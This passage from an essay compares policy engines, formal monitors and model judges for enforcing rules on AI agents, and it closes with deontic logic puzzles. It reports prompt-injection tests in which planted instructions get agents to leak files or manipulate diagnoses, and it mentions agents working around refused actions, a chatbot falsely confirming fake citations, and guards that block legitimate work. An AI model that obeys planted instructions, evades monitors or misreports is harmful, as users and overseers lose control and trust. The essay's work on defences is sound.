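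Cedar's designers considered denying every request on which a rule produces an error. They decided against it because adding one faulty rule to an application with 100 working ones could make it refuse everything. Cedar's response lists any errors, so the company's software can still refuse the call if somebody has written that check. For a medicines tool, refusing seems the better default, although faults elsewhere in the system can then block calls. The guard that Sankar and colleagues wrote in Lean refuses when data are missing. It stopped 1,702 calls on τ²-bench, 72 of them because of faults in the component that supplies the facts.

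Missing data can also make two apparently equivalent conditions in Rego behave differently. A prohibition with the condition `input.user.role != "clinician"` doesn't apply to a user who has no recorded role, because a comparison with something undefined is undefined. The prohibition does apply to that user if its condition is `not input.user.role == "clinician"`.

### Proving what a policy allows

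The decision "Deny" is neither true nor false, but "This policy lets nobody look up a dose" is one or the other. It is a norm-proposition, and a solver can prove it. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, use an encoding in which a policy becomes a formula that is true of exactly the requests it allows:

(some permission fits) ∧ ¬(some prohibition fits)

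If g means "the request is a dose lookup" and c means "the user is a verified clinician", the literal translation of R1 and R5 is (g ∧ c) ∧ ¬g. No request can make this true, so the policy allows nothing, and its author learns that R5 can never take effect before any clinician reports a problem. With the `unless` clause, the formula becomes (g ∧ c) ∧ ¬(g ∧ ¬c), which is true of clinicians' lookups. The solver proves that no member of the public can look up a dose by showing that this formula can't be true together with g and ¬c.

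Running the engine decides one request, whereas a proof like this covers every possible request. A solver can also compare two versions of a policy by searching for a request that one allows and the other doesn't. Amazon's Zelkova translates cloud access policies into solver formulas, and Margrave analyses XACML policies and the effects of changing them. AWS has also proved facts about Cedar's engine itself, for instance that the order of the rules never affects the decision.

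An administrator has to think of the right question before a solver can answer it. PolicySummarizer, a tool by Vatsa and colleagues, instead describes everything a policy allows. It turns the policy's formula into an automaton, a simple machine that accepts exactly the allowed requests, and extracts a pattern from it that describes the resources users can reach. This pattern is exact but often unreadable, so a language model simplifies it. The tool then counts how many strings, up to a fixed length, match both the exact and the simplified pattern. If the overlap is too small, it discards the simplified pattern and returns the exact one.

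In one example, a musician wants to publish a few songs. The policy allows everyone to read everything and then denies access to everything except two kinds of file. The exact pattern is more than 4,000 characters long. The model's version fits on one line, names the two kinds of file, and matches it perfectly.

Vatsa and colleagues tested PolicySummarizer on 41 graduate students and software engineers. The hardest sub-task was to compare two policies and list the paths that the second one had removed access to. The policies looked different but allowed the same requests, so the right answer was "none". Only 16 participants (39.0%) got it right when reading the raw policies, compared with 38 (92.7%) when using PolicySummarizer.

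All participants did the tasks with the raw policies first and then repeated them with the tool, so some of the improvement may come from practice. Vatsa and colleagues estimate that practice alone would have produced at most 28 or 29 correct answers, but they base this on participants' results on a single other sub-task. They also acknowledge that an ordinary equivalence check would have settled this particular question. Still, most participants misread a policy change when they had only the text, and many companies review such changes from the text alone.

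### Engines in front of AI agents

Amazon's AgentCore Policy applies Cedar rules to the tool calls of AI agents. The calls pass through a gateway, and the rules can refer to the tool's arguments and the user's login details. In an example from AWS's guide, only a user called John may use a refund tool, and the limit is "$500 or less". The rule meant to enforce this tests whether the amount is below 500, so John can't refund exactly $500. The engine applies the code without access to the sentence it came from. The guide explains how the service reaches decisions but reports no tests of agents working under it.

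Many rules for agents depend on what led up to a call. Sending an email may be harmless if the agent has read only public pages, and a leak if it has read a confidential file and a web page with planted instructions. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built a monitor called FORGE for such cases. It records messages, tool calls and results in a graph, with an arrow from each event to the later events it may have influenced. The policy is written in Datalog, a language of if-then rules that can follow these arrows back any number of steps. For the health assistant, a FORGE-style policy might contain:

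```
Verified(e) :- LicenceCheckPassed(e).
Verified(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), Verified(f).
Deny(a)     :- GetDose(a), not Verified(a).
```

The sign `:-` means "if". An event counts as verified if it is a passed licence check or depends on a verified event. The monitor denies any dose lookup that isn't verified. As in Cedar, a denial overrides a permission, but if the rules produce neither, FORGE uses the company's default.

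Palumbo and colleagues ran several tests:

| Test | What they measured | Without FORGE | With FORGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions to email secret files | successful leaks | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Drug-safety agents that need approval to query a US government database | unapproved queries in 15 trials | 40 | 0 |
| τ²-bench, airline tasks | tasks completed | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| AgentDojo, a benchmark of planted instructions | successful attacks | 14.1% | 0.9% |
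| AgentDojo, no attack | tasks completed | 83.7% | 62.5% |

It is surprising that a monitor that blocks actions improved the airline results. The agents had the written policy in both conditions, and the whole gain came from tasks in which FORGE had blocked at least one action. Apparently, refusing an action and giving a reason steers the agent back to a permitted way of finishing the task. On AgentDojo, however, about a quarter of the harmless tasks that agents had completed without the monitor failed with it. The monitor was fast even with 32 agents running at once, taking a median of less than a millisecond per decision in the airline tests.

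Sankar and colleagues also measured what happened after their guard, LeanGuard, refused an action. When the guard named the broken rule and gave a hint, agents later met the missing requirement and completed 9.1% of the refused actions, compared with 5.5% after a bare refusal. The team also had Lean search for a small correction to a refused call and prove that the policy allows the corrected version. It found one for 88 of the 252 refusals caused by wrong argument values, typically in two milliseconds. Most of these corrections sent a refund to the customer's original payment method. The team ran this search only on recorded conversations, so no agent has yet received such a correction.

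The telecom results also help explain why success on legitimate tasks fell to 12.5% on DTap with the guard in place. Telecom tasks rarely require an agent to change any data, and their legitimate success rate stayed at about 75% while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. So most of the loss came from a policy that let agents read data but not change it, and a company could avoid much of that loss by allowing the changes its agents need to make.

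### Duties that follow from a permitted action

LeanGuard can require that something, such as the customer's confirmation, has happened before a call. A rule like "After installing software, notify the security officer" is harder to enforce, because the agent hasn't yet had a chance to break it when it asks to install the software. In *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026) criticize Cedar, Rego and XACML for deciding only whether to permit an action and not managing the duties that follow from it. A policy author can add a rule that later checks the log for a notification, but has to connect that check to the installation by hand.

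Their prototype, AgenticRei, is based on Rei, an older policy language with permissions, prohibitions, obligations and dispensations, which release someone from an obligation. It handles the installation as follows:

1. Software between the agent and its tools intercepts the call and reduces it to who is acting, what the action is and what it affects.
2. The engine returns a permission, a prohibition or a default denial. An internal failure counts as a denial. The permission to install software has an obligation attached to it, to notify the security officer, and the engine returns the two together.
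3. The installation goes ahead, and the agent finds the text of the obligation in the tool's result.
4. A separate component records the obligation with a deadline and raises an alert if the agent doesn't fulfil it in time.

The system can waive a duty through a dispensation. In a banking example, an agent that makes a large payment must file a report with the US authorities within 15 days. If the other party belongs to a legally exempt class, a dispensation outranks the obligation, and the agent no longer has to file.

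In preliminary measurements on one machine, each decision took less than 10 milliseconds, including the lookup of any obligations. That is fast enough to check every tool call, but it covers only the time needed to issue a duty. Joshi and colleagues don't report whether agents then performed their duties. They also leave open what should count as proof that a duty was performed, though they suggest a signed receipt from whoever was supposed to get the notice.

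An XACML policy can attach obligations to a Permit or a Deny, and the decision point returns them with the decision. An enforcement point that can't carry out the obligations attached to a Permit is supposed to refuse access. Joshi and colleagues write that they know of no production engine that attaches an obligation to a permission. That complaint is too broad for XACML, whose obligations they acknowledge in their own discussion of related work. There they make a narrower, sound objection that XACML hands the obligations to the enforcement point and doesn't track whether anyone fulfils them later.

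Rego is also more capable than the complaint suggests. Open Policy Agent can return any structured data, so an author could implement R2 in one line:

```
duties contains "add the pharmacist warning" if input.tool == "getDose"
```

A rule that attaches a requirement to a condition is close to a pair in input/output logic. When the condition holds, the engine adds the requirement to a list. It doesn't add the requirement's logical consequences, so nobody gets a duty to "add the pharmacist warning or publish the user's medical history". The list is only data, so the company has to write the software that sets deadlines and sends alerts. Cedar returns no duties, but it names the rules behind each decision, so a company could keep its own table of the duties that go with each rule.

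So AgenticRei mainly adds the tracking and the waivers. It also assigns duties to the agent, whereas XACML assigns them to the enforcement software. XACML's arrangement looks better for notifying the security officer, since ordinary software can send the notice every time and a language model might not. But a duty such as wording a warning to suit a frightened parent has to go to the model.

Neither arrangement helps much with R4, which requires the assistant to state the first-aid dose in an emergency. An engine that evaluates only proposed actions can't detect that the assistant never looked up the dose. To catch the omission, the company would have to query the engine at every turn of the conversation and compare the duties it returns with what the assistant did.

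### Tool calls and free text

Tool calls suit a policy engine because each call has a name and labelled arguments, and the company's records show who is logged in. The engine can therefore look up each fact that a rule mentions. By contrast, the sentence "Take the same as yesterday, but twice as often" has no field marked as a dose for the engine to look up.

The rules for `getDose` therefore don't enforce R1, which forbids the assistant to state a dose. They only forbid it to look one up, and a language model can state the usual dose of ibuprofen without a lookup. Similarly, AgenticRei could attach the pharmacist warning to a permitted lookup, but it couldn't check that the warning appeared in the reply.

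Tests of both agent monitors found this gap. When Palumbo and colleagues excluded AgentDojo attacks whose harmful calls FORGE had blocked, 0.2% of attacks still succeeded, all through the agent's final reply, which FORGE didn't check. The gap was much larger for LeanGuard. In DTap's customer-service and travel tasks, attacks that work through the reply's text succeeded 30.2% of the time with LeanGuard and 41.0% without it. In the medical tasks, five kinds of direct attack, including manipulating a diagnosis and ignoring a patient's allergies, still succeeded between 21.4% and 37.0% of the time.

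The company could also treat sending a reply as an action and have the engine check each reply before the user sees it. R1 would then be a one-line rule that forbids any reply whose `statesDose` field is true. The engine would apply that rule without error, but another program would first have to read the reply and fill in the field.

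## The case for leaving the policy in words and letting a model judge

A program that fills in the `statesDose` field has to recognise "Take the same as yesterday, but twice as often" as a dose, and a language model is the obvious candidate. But a company that trusts a language model to read the reply could have it read the policy as well. Instead of using predicates, pairs and engine rules, the company could give the model the reply and R1 in plain English, and ask whether the reply breaks the rule. A model used this way is a model judge.

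### Terms that nobody can define in advance

R1 is easier to formalise than many real rules, which forbid "harmful" content or "medical advice". Suppose the company replaced R1 with "Do not give medical advice". "You should see a doctor about that" is literally medical advice, but no company would want to block it. "Most rashes like that clear up in a week" contains no instruction, yet it might persuade a worried parent to stay at home. A programmer could add a predicate for each such case but would never cover them all.

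The rules in DAPRECO include the vague term "clear and plain language", and those in the Nationality Act program include "good character". Both systems encode how the term connects to the rest of a rule, but someone else has to decide whether it applies in a given case. A defender of model judges can argue that applying a policy consists mostly of making such decisions.

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, gives this argument a philosophical basis, drawing on Ronald Dworkin and Ludwig Wittgenstein. Sarma uses "norm" more narrowly than deontic logicians do. For Sarma, an engineer can list rules such as "Do not output X", but a norm such as "Do not assert anything without adequate evidence" also covers situations nobody foresaw, so no finite list of rules can approximate it. Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Act*, make the practical case that organisations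 already write their rules in natural language and that language models can apply them in that form, taking the context into account. In their design, an agent consults the rules before every consequential action, then proceeds, corrects itself or refers the matter to a human.

Sarma would reject that design. Training on human feedback reduces all values to a single score, so in Sarma's view the resulting model can trade any value against any other and can't treat anything as strictly off limits. That argument concerns agents that are supposed to respect norms themselves. A judge only has to evaluate responses, which it can do without being bound by norms itself. Sarma's warning applies more directly to a company that asks its assistant to check its own replies. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 American case, lawyers asked ChatGPT whether the court cases it had cited were real, and it wrongly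 confirmed that they were.

### From prompt to verdict

Earlier safety models, such as Llama Guard and WildGuard, learned a fixed list of harm categories during training and adapt poorly to new ones. Newer models specialise in applying whatever policy a company puts in the prompt. DynaGuard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard are two open examples. Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) explain in *ADAGUARD* how they built such a model at the bank Capital One.

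AdaGuard's prompt contains a text and a list of policies. For each policy, the model returns COMPLIANCE or VIOLATION, with or without an explanation. Applied to R1 and the reply about yesterday's tablets, a full answer might look like this:

| Part of the answer | What the model might write |
|---|---|
| Understanding of the text | The reply tells the user to take yesterday's amount twice as often. |
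| Understanding of the policy | R1 covers any statement of how much medicine to take, or how often. |
| How the policy applies | The reply changes how often the user takes the medicine. |
| Verdict | VIOLATION |

Kazemi Rad and colleagues trained and tested AdaGuard on users' messages, not on assistants' replies, so this example goes beyond their evidence.

Explanations take time to generate, and most cases don't need them. AdaGuard therefore has a mode in which it first rates how hard each policy is to apply to the text, and explains its verdict only for the hard ones. It learned this in two stages:

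1. The team collected public datasets of harmful and harmless prompts. Language models turned the categories in these datasets into more than 10,000 policy descriptions and wrote explanations and verdicts for matching prompts. Where three models disagreed about a verdict, the team counted the case as hard. AdaGuard then learned to imitate these answers.
2. In reinforcement learning, AdaGuard earned rewards for correct verdicts. Whenever it chose to explain a verdict, the team also had it judge the same case without an explanation. It earned the highest reward when the explanation had corrected a wrong verdict, and the heaviest penalty when the explanation had spoiled a right one.

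The main test used 12,291 prompts with an average of 6.6 policies each, from categories that the team kept out of the training data. A prompt counts as a violation if it breaks any of its policies. The scores below are F1 scores, which reach 100 for a perfect judge and fall when it misses violations or raises false alarms.

| Model | Unseen policies | Standard safety tests | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|
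| AdaGuard, no explanations | 86.6 | 89.8 | 2.6 |
| AdaGuard, explains hard cases | 88.2 | 90.8 | 7.5 |
| AdaGuard, explains everything | 88.2 | 90.0 | 11.6 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, low effort | 86.7 | 91.2 | 8.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, high effort | 77.7 | 82.8 | 63.0 |
| DynaGuard-8b, with explanations | 79.4 | 84.8 | 6.7 |
| WildGuard-7b, fixed categories | 77.5 | 78.9 | 1.4 |
| Gemma-4-26b, no safety-judge training | 88.8 | 90.6 | 3.9 |

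AdaGuard does well for a model with about 4 billion parameters, as its closest rivals have 20 billion or more. Longer reasoning doesn't reliably help. Gpt-oss-safeguard took almost eight times as long at high effort as at low effort and scored nine points lower on unseen policies.

The test is a weaker guide to how these models would handle R1. WildGuard adapts poorly to new policies but still scored 77.5, so a model can apparently do well just by recognising harmful requests. But R1 forbids ordinary information, of the sort printed on every packet of ibuprofen. Language models also produced the "correct" verdicts, so the scores measure agreement with other models. One of those models was a larger Gemma, and this may have raised the scores of both Gemma-4-26b and AdaGuard, which is built on a small Gemma model.

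A company also needs to know which rule a text broke. When Kazemi Rad and colleagues scored each policy separately, AdaGuard's F1 was 80.1. That isn't directly comparable with the 88.2 for whole prompts, because violations are much rarer among individual policies. Still, the score was 90.0 on easy policies and only 63.5 on hard ones. The hard policies are the main reason for using a judge that can interpret words.

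### Verdicts that can't all be true

"This reply breaks R1" is a compliance claim, so a model judge's verdict is true or false, like the verdict of a program that evaluates ¬d. The program, however, works out all its verdicts from the same values of d and w, so they have to fit together. A model judge has no such constraint. For R1 to R3 there are eight possible combinations of verdicts, and only four of them can be true of any reply:

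| R1 | R2 | R3 | What the reply contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| broken | kept | kept | a dose and the warning |
| broken | broken | kept | a dose without the warning |
| kept | kept | broken | the warning without a dose |
| kept | kept | kept | neither |

If a judge reports that a reply keeps R1 and breaks R2, its verdicts together imply that the reply both states a dose and doesn't. A few lines of code could catch this contradiction and send the reply to a human. The code wouldn't catch a judge that counts "no more than eight tablets a day" as a dose on Monday but not on Tuesday, because the verdicts within each day are consistent with each other. If the policy settles what a dose is, one of those verdicts is false. If it doesn't, the judge is in effect making policy, and that policy changes from day to day.

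AdaGuard's two labels also share a drawback with the formula d → w. A reply without a dose gets COMPLIANCE for R2, although R2 never applied to it. This may appear in the explanation, but the label doesn't show it.

AdaGuard's training gives some idea of how unstable a model's verdicts can be. Towards the end, in the cases the model chose to explain, writing the explanation changed about 23% of its verdicts from wrong to right and about 17% from right to wrong. So in about two out of five of these cases, the same model reached opposite verdicts on the same text and policy, depending on whether it wrote out its reasons first. The model had rated these cases as hard, and chance variation between runs probably accounts for some of the difference. The explanations helped on balance, but a company that turned them off to save time would get different verdicts under the same policy.

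### How language models reason about "must" and "may"

In *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether a model's answers are consistent with one another. They gave five models from 2024 a premise about what someone must or may do, and asked whether a conclusion followed. They used 640 problems of this kind, in 11 patterns, and another 480 with two premises. Some problems had ordinary content, some contradicted common sense ("It is not obligatory to care for your children"), and some used made-up words. They also used a parallel set about what is certain or possible, to compare the results with reasoning that doesn't involve rules.

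GPT-4o did best overall on the problems about rules. It got 84.2% of the single-premise problems right with no examples in the prompt, and 97.0% when the prompt included a worked example of each pattern. The average hides some odd results:

| Inference | Expected answer | No examples | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You must do A", so "You may do A" | follows | 56.7% | 81.7% | 78.3% |
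| "A is not permitted", so "A is not obligatory" | follows | 100% | 100% | 78.3% |
| "A is not permitted", so "You must not do A" | follows | 71.7% | 90.0% | 31.7% |
| "You must do A", so "You must do A or B" | doesn't follow | 40.0% | 100% | 100% |

The first two inferences are logically equivalent, since each is the other turned round, so it is inconsistent to accept one and reject the other. Without examples, GPT-4o always accepted the second but accepted the first only a little more than half the time. The wording of the problems is partly to blame. GPT-4o rejected the conclusion "You can choose to take care of your health" because "can choose to" suggests that doing so is optional. That is a reasonable reading of the English, and arguably a better one than the expected answer assumes.

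The third inference is more worrying for a usage policy, because policies use "is not permitted" and "must not" interchangeably. GPT-4o accepted it every time when the content was ordinary, but only 45% of the time when the content contradicted common sense. Across all the single-premise problems, its accuracy was 94.0% on the first kind of content and 72.3% on the second. Company rules can also look wrong to an outsider. R3 requires the assistant to leave out a safety warning, and a judge with the same bias might be less likely to report a violation when a reply includes it.

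The last inference is Ross's oddity, which standard deontic logic and all four output operations accept. Ozeki and colleagues count rejecting it as correct because people find it strange. GPT-4o rejected it every time once the prompt included an example, but the example had the same form as the problems, so the improvement may come from matching surface patterns.

Models have become much better at reasoning since 2024, so these percentages probably understate what a current judge can do. A company could still test a judge the same way, by asking it logically equivalent questions about the company's own rules and counting the mismatched answers.

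Newer models have trouble when nobody states the rule. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) placed a newcomer agent in a group that shared its reasoning only with agents that followed an unstated rule, such as including a certain symbol in every message. An agent with only a memory of earlier rounds mostly failed to learn the rule, even when it ran on a version of Claude Sonnet. Agents with an added component for working out the rule did better, but they also copied the group's irrelevant habits. A company that gives its judge approved replies instead of a written policy may have the same problem.

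### Agreement between judges and people

To check the data behind AdaGuard, Kazemi Rad and colleagues asked a human annotator to score 82 generated explanations that a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, had already scored. The annotator and the model agreed on whether the final verdict was correct in 92.7% of cases. Some agreement would occur by chance because most verdicts are COMPLIANCE, and the chance-corrected agreement was 0.915, where 1 is perfect. Chance-corrected agreement was lower, at 0.822, on whether the explanation had drawn the policy's boundaries correctly, the kind of question raised by "no more than eight tablets a day".

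These figures are encouraging, but they come from one person scoring material based on synthetic policies. They can't show whether several people would agree about what a policy forbids, and if people disagree, no judge can agree with all of them.

OpenAI has a set of test scenarios, called Model Spec Evals, for its published specification. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the scenarios cover as many of the document's assertions as possible, and OpenAI uses them partly to check whether models interpret the text as intended. OpenAI also revises the text when it finds that reasonable interpretations lead to different behaviour. A policy team could use a model judge in the same way. If the judge gives different verdicts on similar replies, the rule may be badly worded.

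### Policies that ask for judgement

The Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. It has some hard rules that neither developers nor users can override, and a larger number of defaults that they can. For grey areas, it offers lists of considerations to balance, which OpenAI calls decision rubrics. For example, an agent that might cause side effects should avoid irreversible steps and keep its actions in proportion to the goal, but also finish the task efficiently. OpenAI writes that such rubrics avoid "pretending there is a single mechanical rule", and a policy engine would need roughly that kind of rule.

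The October 2026 revision relies even more on judgement. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand human intentions and values to act well in situations their instructions don't cover. The new version groups its guidance under five values, including harm minimisation and faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new version also drops much of the detailed style guidance and adds a subsection on using context.

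*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that shows how hard the policy would be to formalise. A model that follows instructions only literally is of little use in cases nobody anticipated, but one that privately decides what someone "really" wants takes the decision away from them. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that they could regret it, but it must not treat its own prediction as their decision. To check compliance, a judge would have to tell whether the model had helped the user to reflect or had worn them down, and no field in a log records that difference.

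Microsoft's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, published in September 2026, is stricter than OpenAI's rubric, which weighs side effects against finishing the task. Microsoft's draft ranks human control above finishing a task in every case covered by its rules, and a model must fail the task rather than work around them, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). The 37-page draft is meant to guide the company's models from 2027, Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts in an interview carried by Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026).

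A fixed order is easier to check but still requires judgement. When the FORGE monitor refused an action in the airline tests, agents often found a permitted way to finish the task, as their developers wanted. Somebody has to decide whether the second attempt was a legitimate alternative or a workaround.

OpenAI doesn't want to leave everything to judgement either. It argues that if the only rule were "be helpful and safe", people would have no way to debate what a model should refuse, and the model would make all those decisions itself. The company compares its document to a constitution that needs case law, and includes short examples of compliant and non-compliant replies to hard prompts. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't help in difficult cases. That would be a serious weakness in a policy written for a model judge, because without examples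 close to the boundary, little keeps the judge's verdicts consistent across similar cases.

### No proof and no stable record

Someone who prefers formal rules will object that a model judge proves nothing. A third party can rederive the result from Amazon's solver, and Cedar lists the rules that determined each decision. A model judge gives only a label and perhaps an explanation. Bandara and colleagues concede that the same question can get different answers on different runs. They also warn that hostile text can manipulate a model, so a reply that quotes a malicious web page might influence the judge that reads it.

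The explanation isn't a reliable record of why the judge reached its verdict. It may read well and still support the wrong verdict. Kazemi Rad and colleagues had to design AdaGuard's rewards so that a well-written explanation couldn't reduce the penalty for a wrong verdict.

Defenders of model judges can fairly reply that a judge does identify the rule when it returns a separate verdict for each one, and that the company can record the verdict along with the text, the policy and the model version. The company can also make repeated runs more alike by having the model always choose the most probable next word, as Ozeki and colleagues did in their tests. The proofs from Amazon's solver also depend on language models, which translate the text before the solver starts work.

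That argument holds for an auditor assessing a single reply, since a formal checker would need a model to read the reply anyway. It doesn't help a company that wants to know before release what its policy allows. A solver can determine this for every possible call to the `getDose` tool, but running a model judge on ten thousand replies would show only how often the judge was right about those replies.

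## What each approach says after a rule has been broken

Suppose a user asks the health assistant about ibuprofen, and it replies, "Take two tablets every six hours." The user is not a clinician and there is no emergency, so the reply breaks R1. The user has already read it, and R2 now requires the pharmacist warning, although the company wrote R1 so that no reply would need one.

R2 is a contrary-to-duty rule, which applies only after somebody has broken another rule. Such rules are common. Data-protection law, for example, sets out what organisations must do after a data breach they had a duty to prevent. A useful checker should report both that the ibuprofen reply broke R1 and that the assistant must still warn the user.

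### A broken rule among the premises

A programmer who enters R1 as the bare statement ¬d gets neither result. The fact d contradicts it, so a theorem prover can derive both "add the warning" and "leave the warning out".

Amazon's customers make this mistake too. AWS calls bare assertions "the most common anti-pattern and the most damaging", because they make whole categories of input return IMPOSSIBLE. According to AWS's *GuardrailAutomatedReasoningFinding*, this result means that contradictions in the premises or rules prevent any valid conclusion. The service doesn't derive arbitrary statements from those contradictions.

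Suppose the service had extracted R1 as `(not statesDose)`. The result would then depend on whether the dose appeared among the premises, which supply the context, or among the claims, which the service checks. By AWS's definitions, these two exchanges should come out differently:

| Question | Answer | Where the dose appears | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What did the assistant do?" | "It stated a dose." | claim | INVALID |
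| "The assistant stated a dose. Does it owe the user a warning?" | "Yes." | premise | IMPOSSIBLE |

The first result is wrong, because the assistant did state a dose. The second doesn't answer the question R2 was written to settle. AWS advises developers who get IMPOSSIBLE to look for contradictory statements in the input, and then for conflicting rules in the policy. They would find neither here, since the user's report is accurate and R1 doesn't conflict with R2.

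AWS's remedy is to rewrite a bare assertion as an if-then rule or delete it. R1 has no condition to put after the "if", but the company can write a rule about what follows from stating a dose:

```
(=> statesDose breaksR1)
(=> statesDose warningRequired)
```

The premise `statesDose = true` no longer contradicts anything, and the solver can prove both that the reply broke R1 and that the warning is due. So a policy written as statements can handle the case, as long as it doesn't include a statement that the assistant obeys the policy. AWS still recommends bare assertions for limits that always hold, such as "account balance can never be negative", but that premise is safe only if the bank doesn't allow overdrafts.

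### One verdict for two different replies

The compliance formula for R1 to R3 avoids the contradiction, but it gives the same verdict on a dose with the warning and a dose without it:

| Reply | R1: ¬d | R2: d → w | R3: ¬d → ¬w | Whole formula | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no dose, no warning | true | true | true | **true** | 0 |
| no dose, warning | true | true | false | **false** | 1 |
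| dose, warning | false | true | true | **false** | 5 |
| dose, no warning | false | false | true | **false** | 8 |

The company could delete R2 without changing the overall verdict on any reply. If a reply contains no dose, d → w is automatically true, and if it contains one, R1 already makes the whole formula false. The same is true of any contrary-to-duty rule that a checker joins to the rule it depends on.

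Temporal formulas have this problem over a whole conversation. Once the assistant has stated a dose, a formula that combines R1 and R2 stays false whatever the assistant does next, so a warning in the following message doesn't change the monitor's result. A model judge that only reports whether a reply breaks any rule also gives the same result for the second, third and fourth rows.

Defenders of compliance formulas can reply that nobody has to join the rules together. In *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, each norm has a positive weight, and the agent chooses the option whose broken norms have the lowest total weight. The last column of the table uses invented weights of 5 for R1, 3 for R2 and 1 for R3. With any positive weights, breaking R1 alone gives a lower total than breaking both R1 and R2, so adding the warning to a stated dose lowers the total. If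 the norms depend only on what the agent believes, and its beliefs are correct, a standard type of solver can find the option with the lowest total.

Someone still has to choose the weights. If all three rules had a weight of 1, giving a stranger a dose with a warning would count as no worse than adding an unnecessary warning to a harmless reply.

Policy engines can also keep the rules from interfering with each other. In Rego, one rule can set `allow` to false for a reply with a dose while another adds the pharmacist warning to `duties`. AgenticRei is less suited to this case because it attaches follow-up duties to permitted actions, and R1 forbids giving a dose.

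### Chisholm's puzzle

In standard deontic logic, the fact d and R1's O(¬d) can both be true, so a broken rule alone causes no contradiction. Problems arise when R2 and R3 are added. In Chisholm's example, a man ought to go and help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming, and if he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them. He doesn't go. For the health assistant, leaving out the dose corresponds to going, and leaving out the warning corresponds to telling the neighbours.

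One natural translation leads to a contradiction in a few steps:

1. R1 is O(¬d).
2. R3 is O(¬d → ¬w).
3. By principle K, these two give O(¬w), so the assistant must leave the warning out.
4. R2 is d → O(w).
5. The assistant stated a dose, so d is true, and R2 gives O(w). The assistant must add the warning.
6. By principle D, O(w) implies ¬O(¬w), which contradicts step 3.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* derives the same kind of contradiction from a different story, about whether someone must apologise. Since the original sentences seem consistent, it concludes that something must be wrong with the translation, standard deontic logic or our intuitions.

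Changing the translation doesn't help much. The operator O can cover a whole conditional or only its then-part, which gives two versions of R2 and two of R3:

| R2 | R3 | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| d → O(w) | O(¬d → ¬w) | The rules and the fact d contradict each other. |
| O(d → w) | O(¬d → ¬w) | R2 follows from R1. |
| d → O(w) | ¬d → O(¬w) | R3 follows from the fact d. |
| O(d → w) | ¬d → O(¬w) | R2 follows from R1, and R3 follows from d. |

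In the second row, no acceptable world contains a dose under R1, so "if there is a dose, there is a warning" and "if there is a dose, publish the user's medical history" are both true in every acceptable world. The logic therefore counts both as obligatory, but it can't derive that the assistant must now add the warning. In the third row, R3 is true only because its if-part is false. Any other rule for replies without a dose would be true for the same reason, whether or not the company had written it.

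The third row gives O(¬d) and O(w). Both must hold in every acceptable world, so the only acceptable reply omits the dose and includes the warning, which is what R3 was meant to forbid. An auditor might still accept this row, since each obligation looks right and R3 doesn't apply to a reply with a dose.

*Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) traces the difficulty to the logic's division of worlds into ideal and non-ideal. A dose with the warning is better than a dose without it, but neither is ideal, so the logic cannot rank one above the other. Ranking them would require at least three grades of worlds.

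Hage has another diagnosis, which *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations* (Kjos-Hanssen, 2026) quotes from a book review. Some deontic reasoning is about what would ideally be the case, and some is about what to do in the real world. Hage thinks a single logic can hardly handle both kinds unless it keeps them in separate parts. For example, "leave the warning out" belongs to the ideal reply, and "add the warning" belongs to the present situation. A program that lists obligations should therefore label which of the two kinds it is computing.

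### The same rules as pairs

With d as the input, simple-minded output and basic output give the same sensible result. R1 yields ¬d, R2 yields w, and R3 doesn't apply, so the obligations are "state no dose" and "add the warning". The first conflicts with the facts, which shows that the assistant has broken a rule.

Reusable output explodes. In the first round it derives ¬d and w, and in the second it adds them to the facts, which already include d. The contradictory facts trigger every rule, including R3, which yields ¬w, so the output contains both w and ¬w, and everything follows. Basic reusable output fails in the same way. Reusing ¬d assumes that the assistant has kept R1, although the input states that it hasn't.

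Simple-minded output avoided a contradiction only because R1 and R2 have compatible requirements. If R2 had been "If you state a dose, state the lowest one," its output would contradict R1's, because anyone who states the lowest dose states a dose. A puzzle by James Forrester, retold in *Rational Monotony in I O Logic*, has the same form. In it, Smith ought not to kill Jones, but if he does kill him, he ought to do so gently.

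### Dropping the rule that the assistant broke

Makinson and van der Torre worked out their remedy in *Constraints for Input/Output Logics* (2001). It comes from the theory of belief change, where someone who learns a fact that contradicts their beliefs gives up as few of them as possible. In constrained output, the program gives up as few rules as possible, using two definitions:

- maxfamily(G, A) is the collection of all maximal sets of rules G′ ⊆ G for which out(G′, A) is consistent with the facts A. "Maximal" means that adding any other rule from G would destroy the consistency.
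- outfamily(G, A) is the collection of outputs that these sets produce.

For the ibuprofen reply, the calculation with reusable output looks like this:

| Rules kept | Output, apart from further consequences | Consistent with d? |
|---|---|---|
| R1, R2, R3 | everything | no |
| R1, R2 | ¬d, w | no |
| R1, R3 | ¬d, ¬w | no |
| R2, R3 | w | yes |

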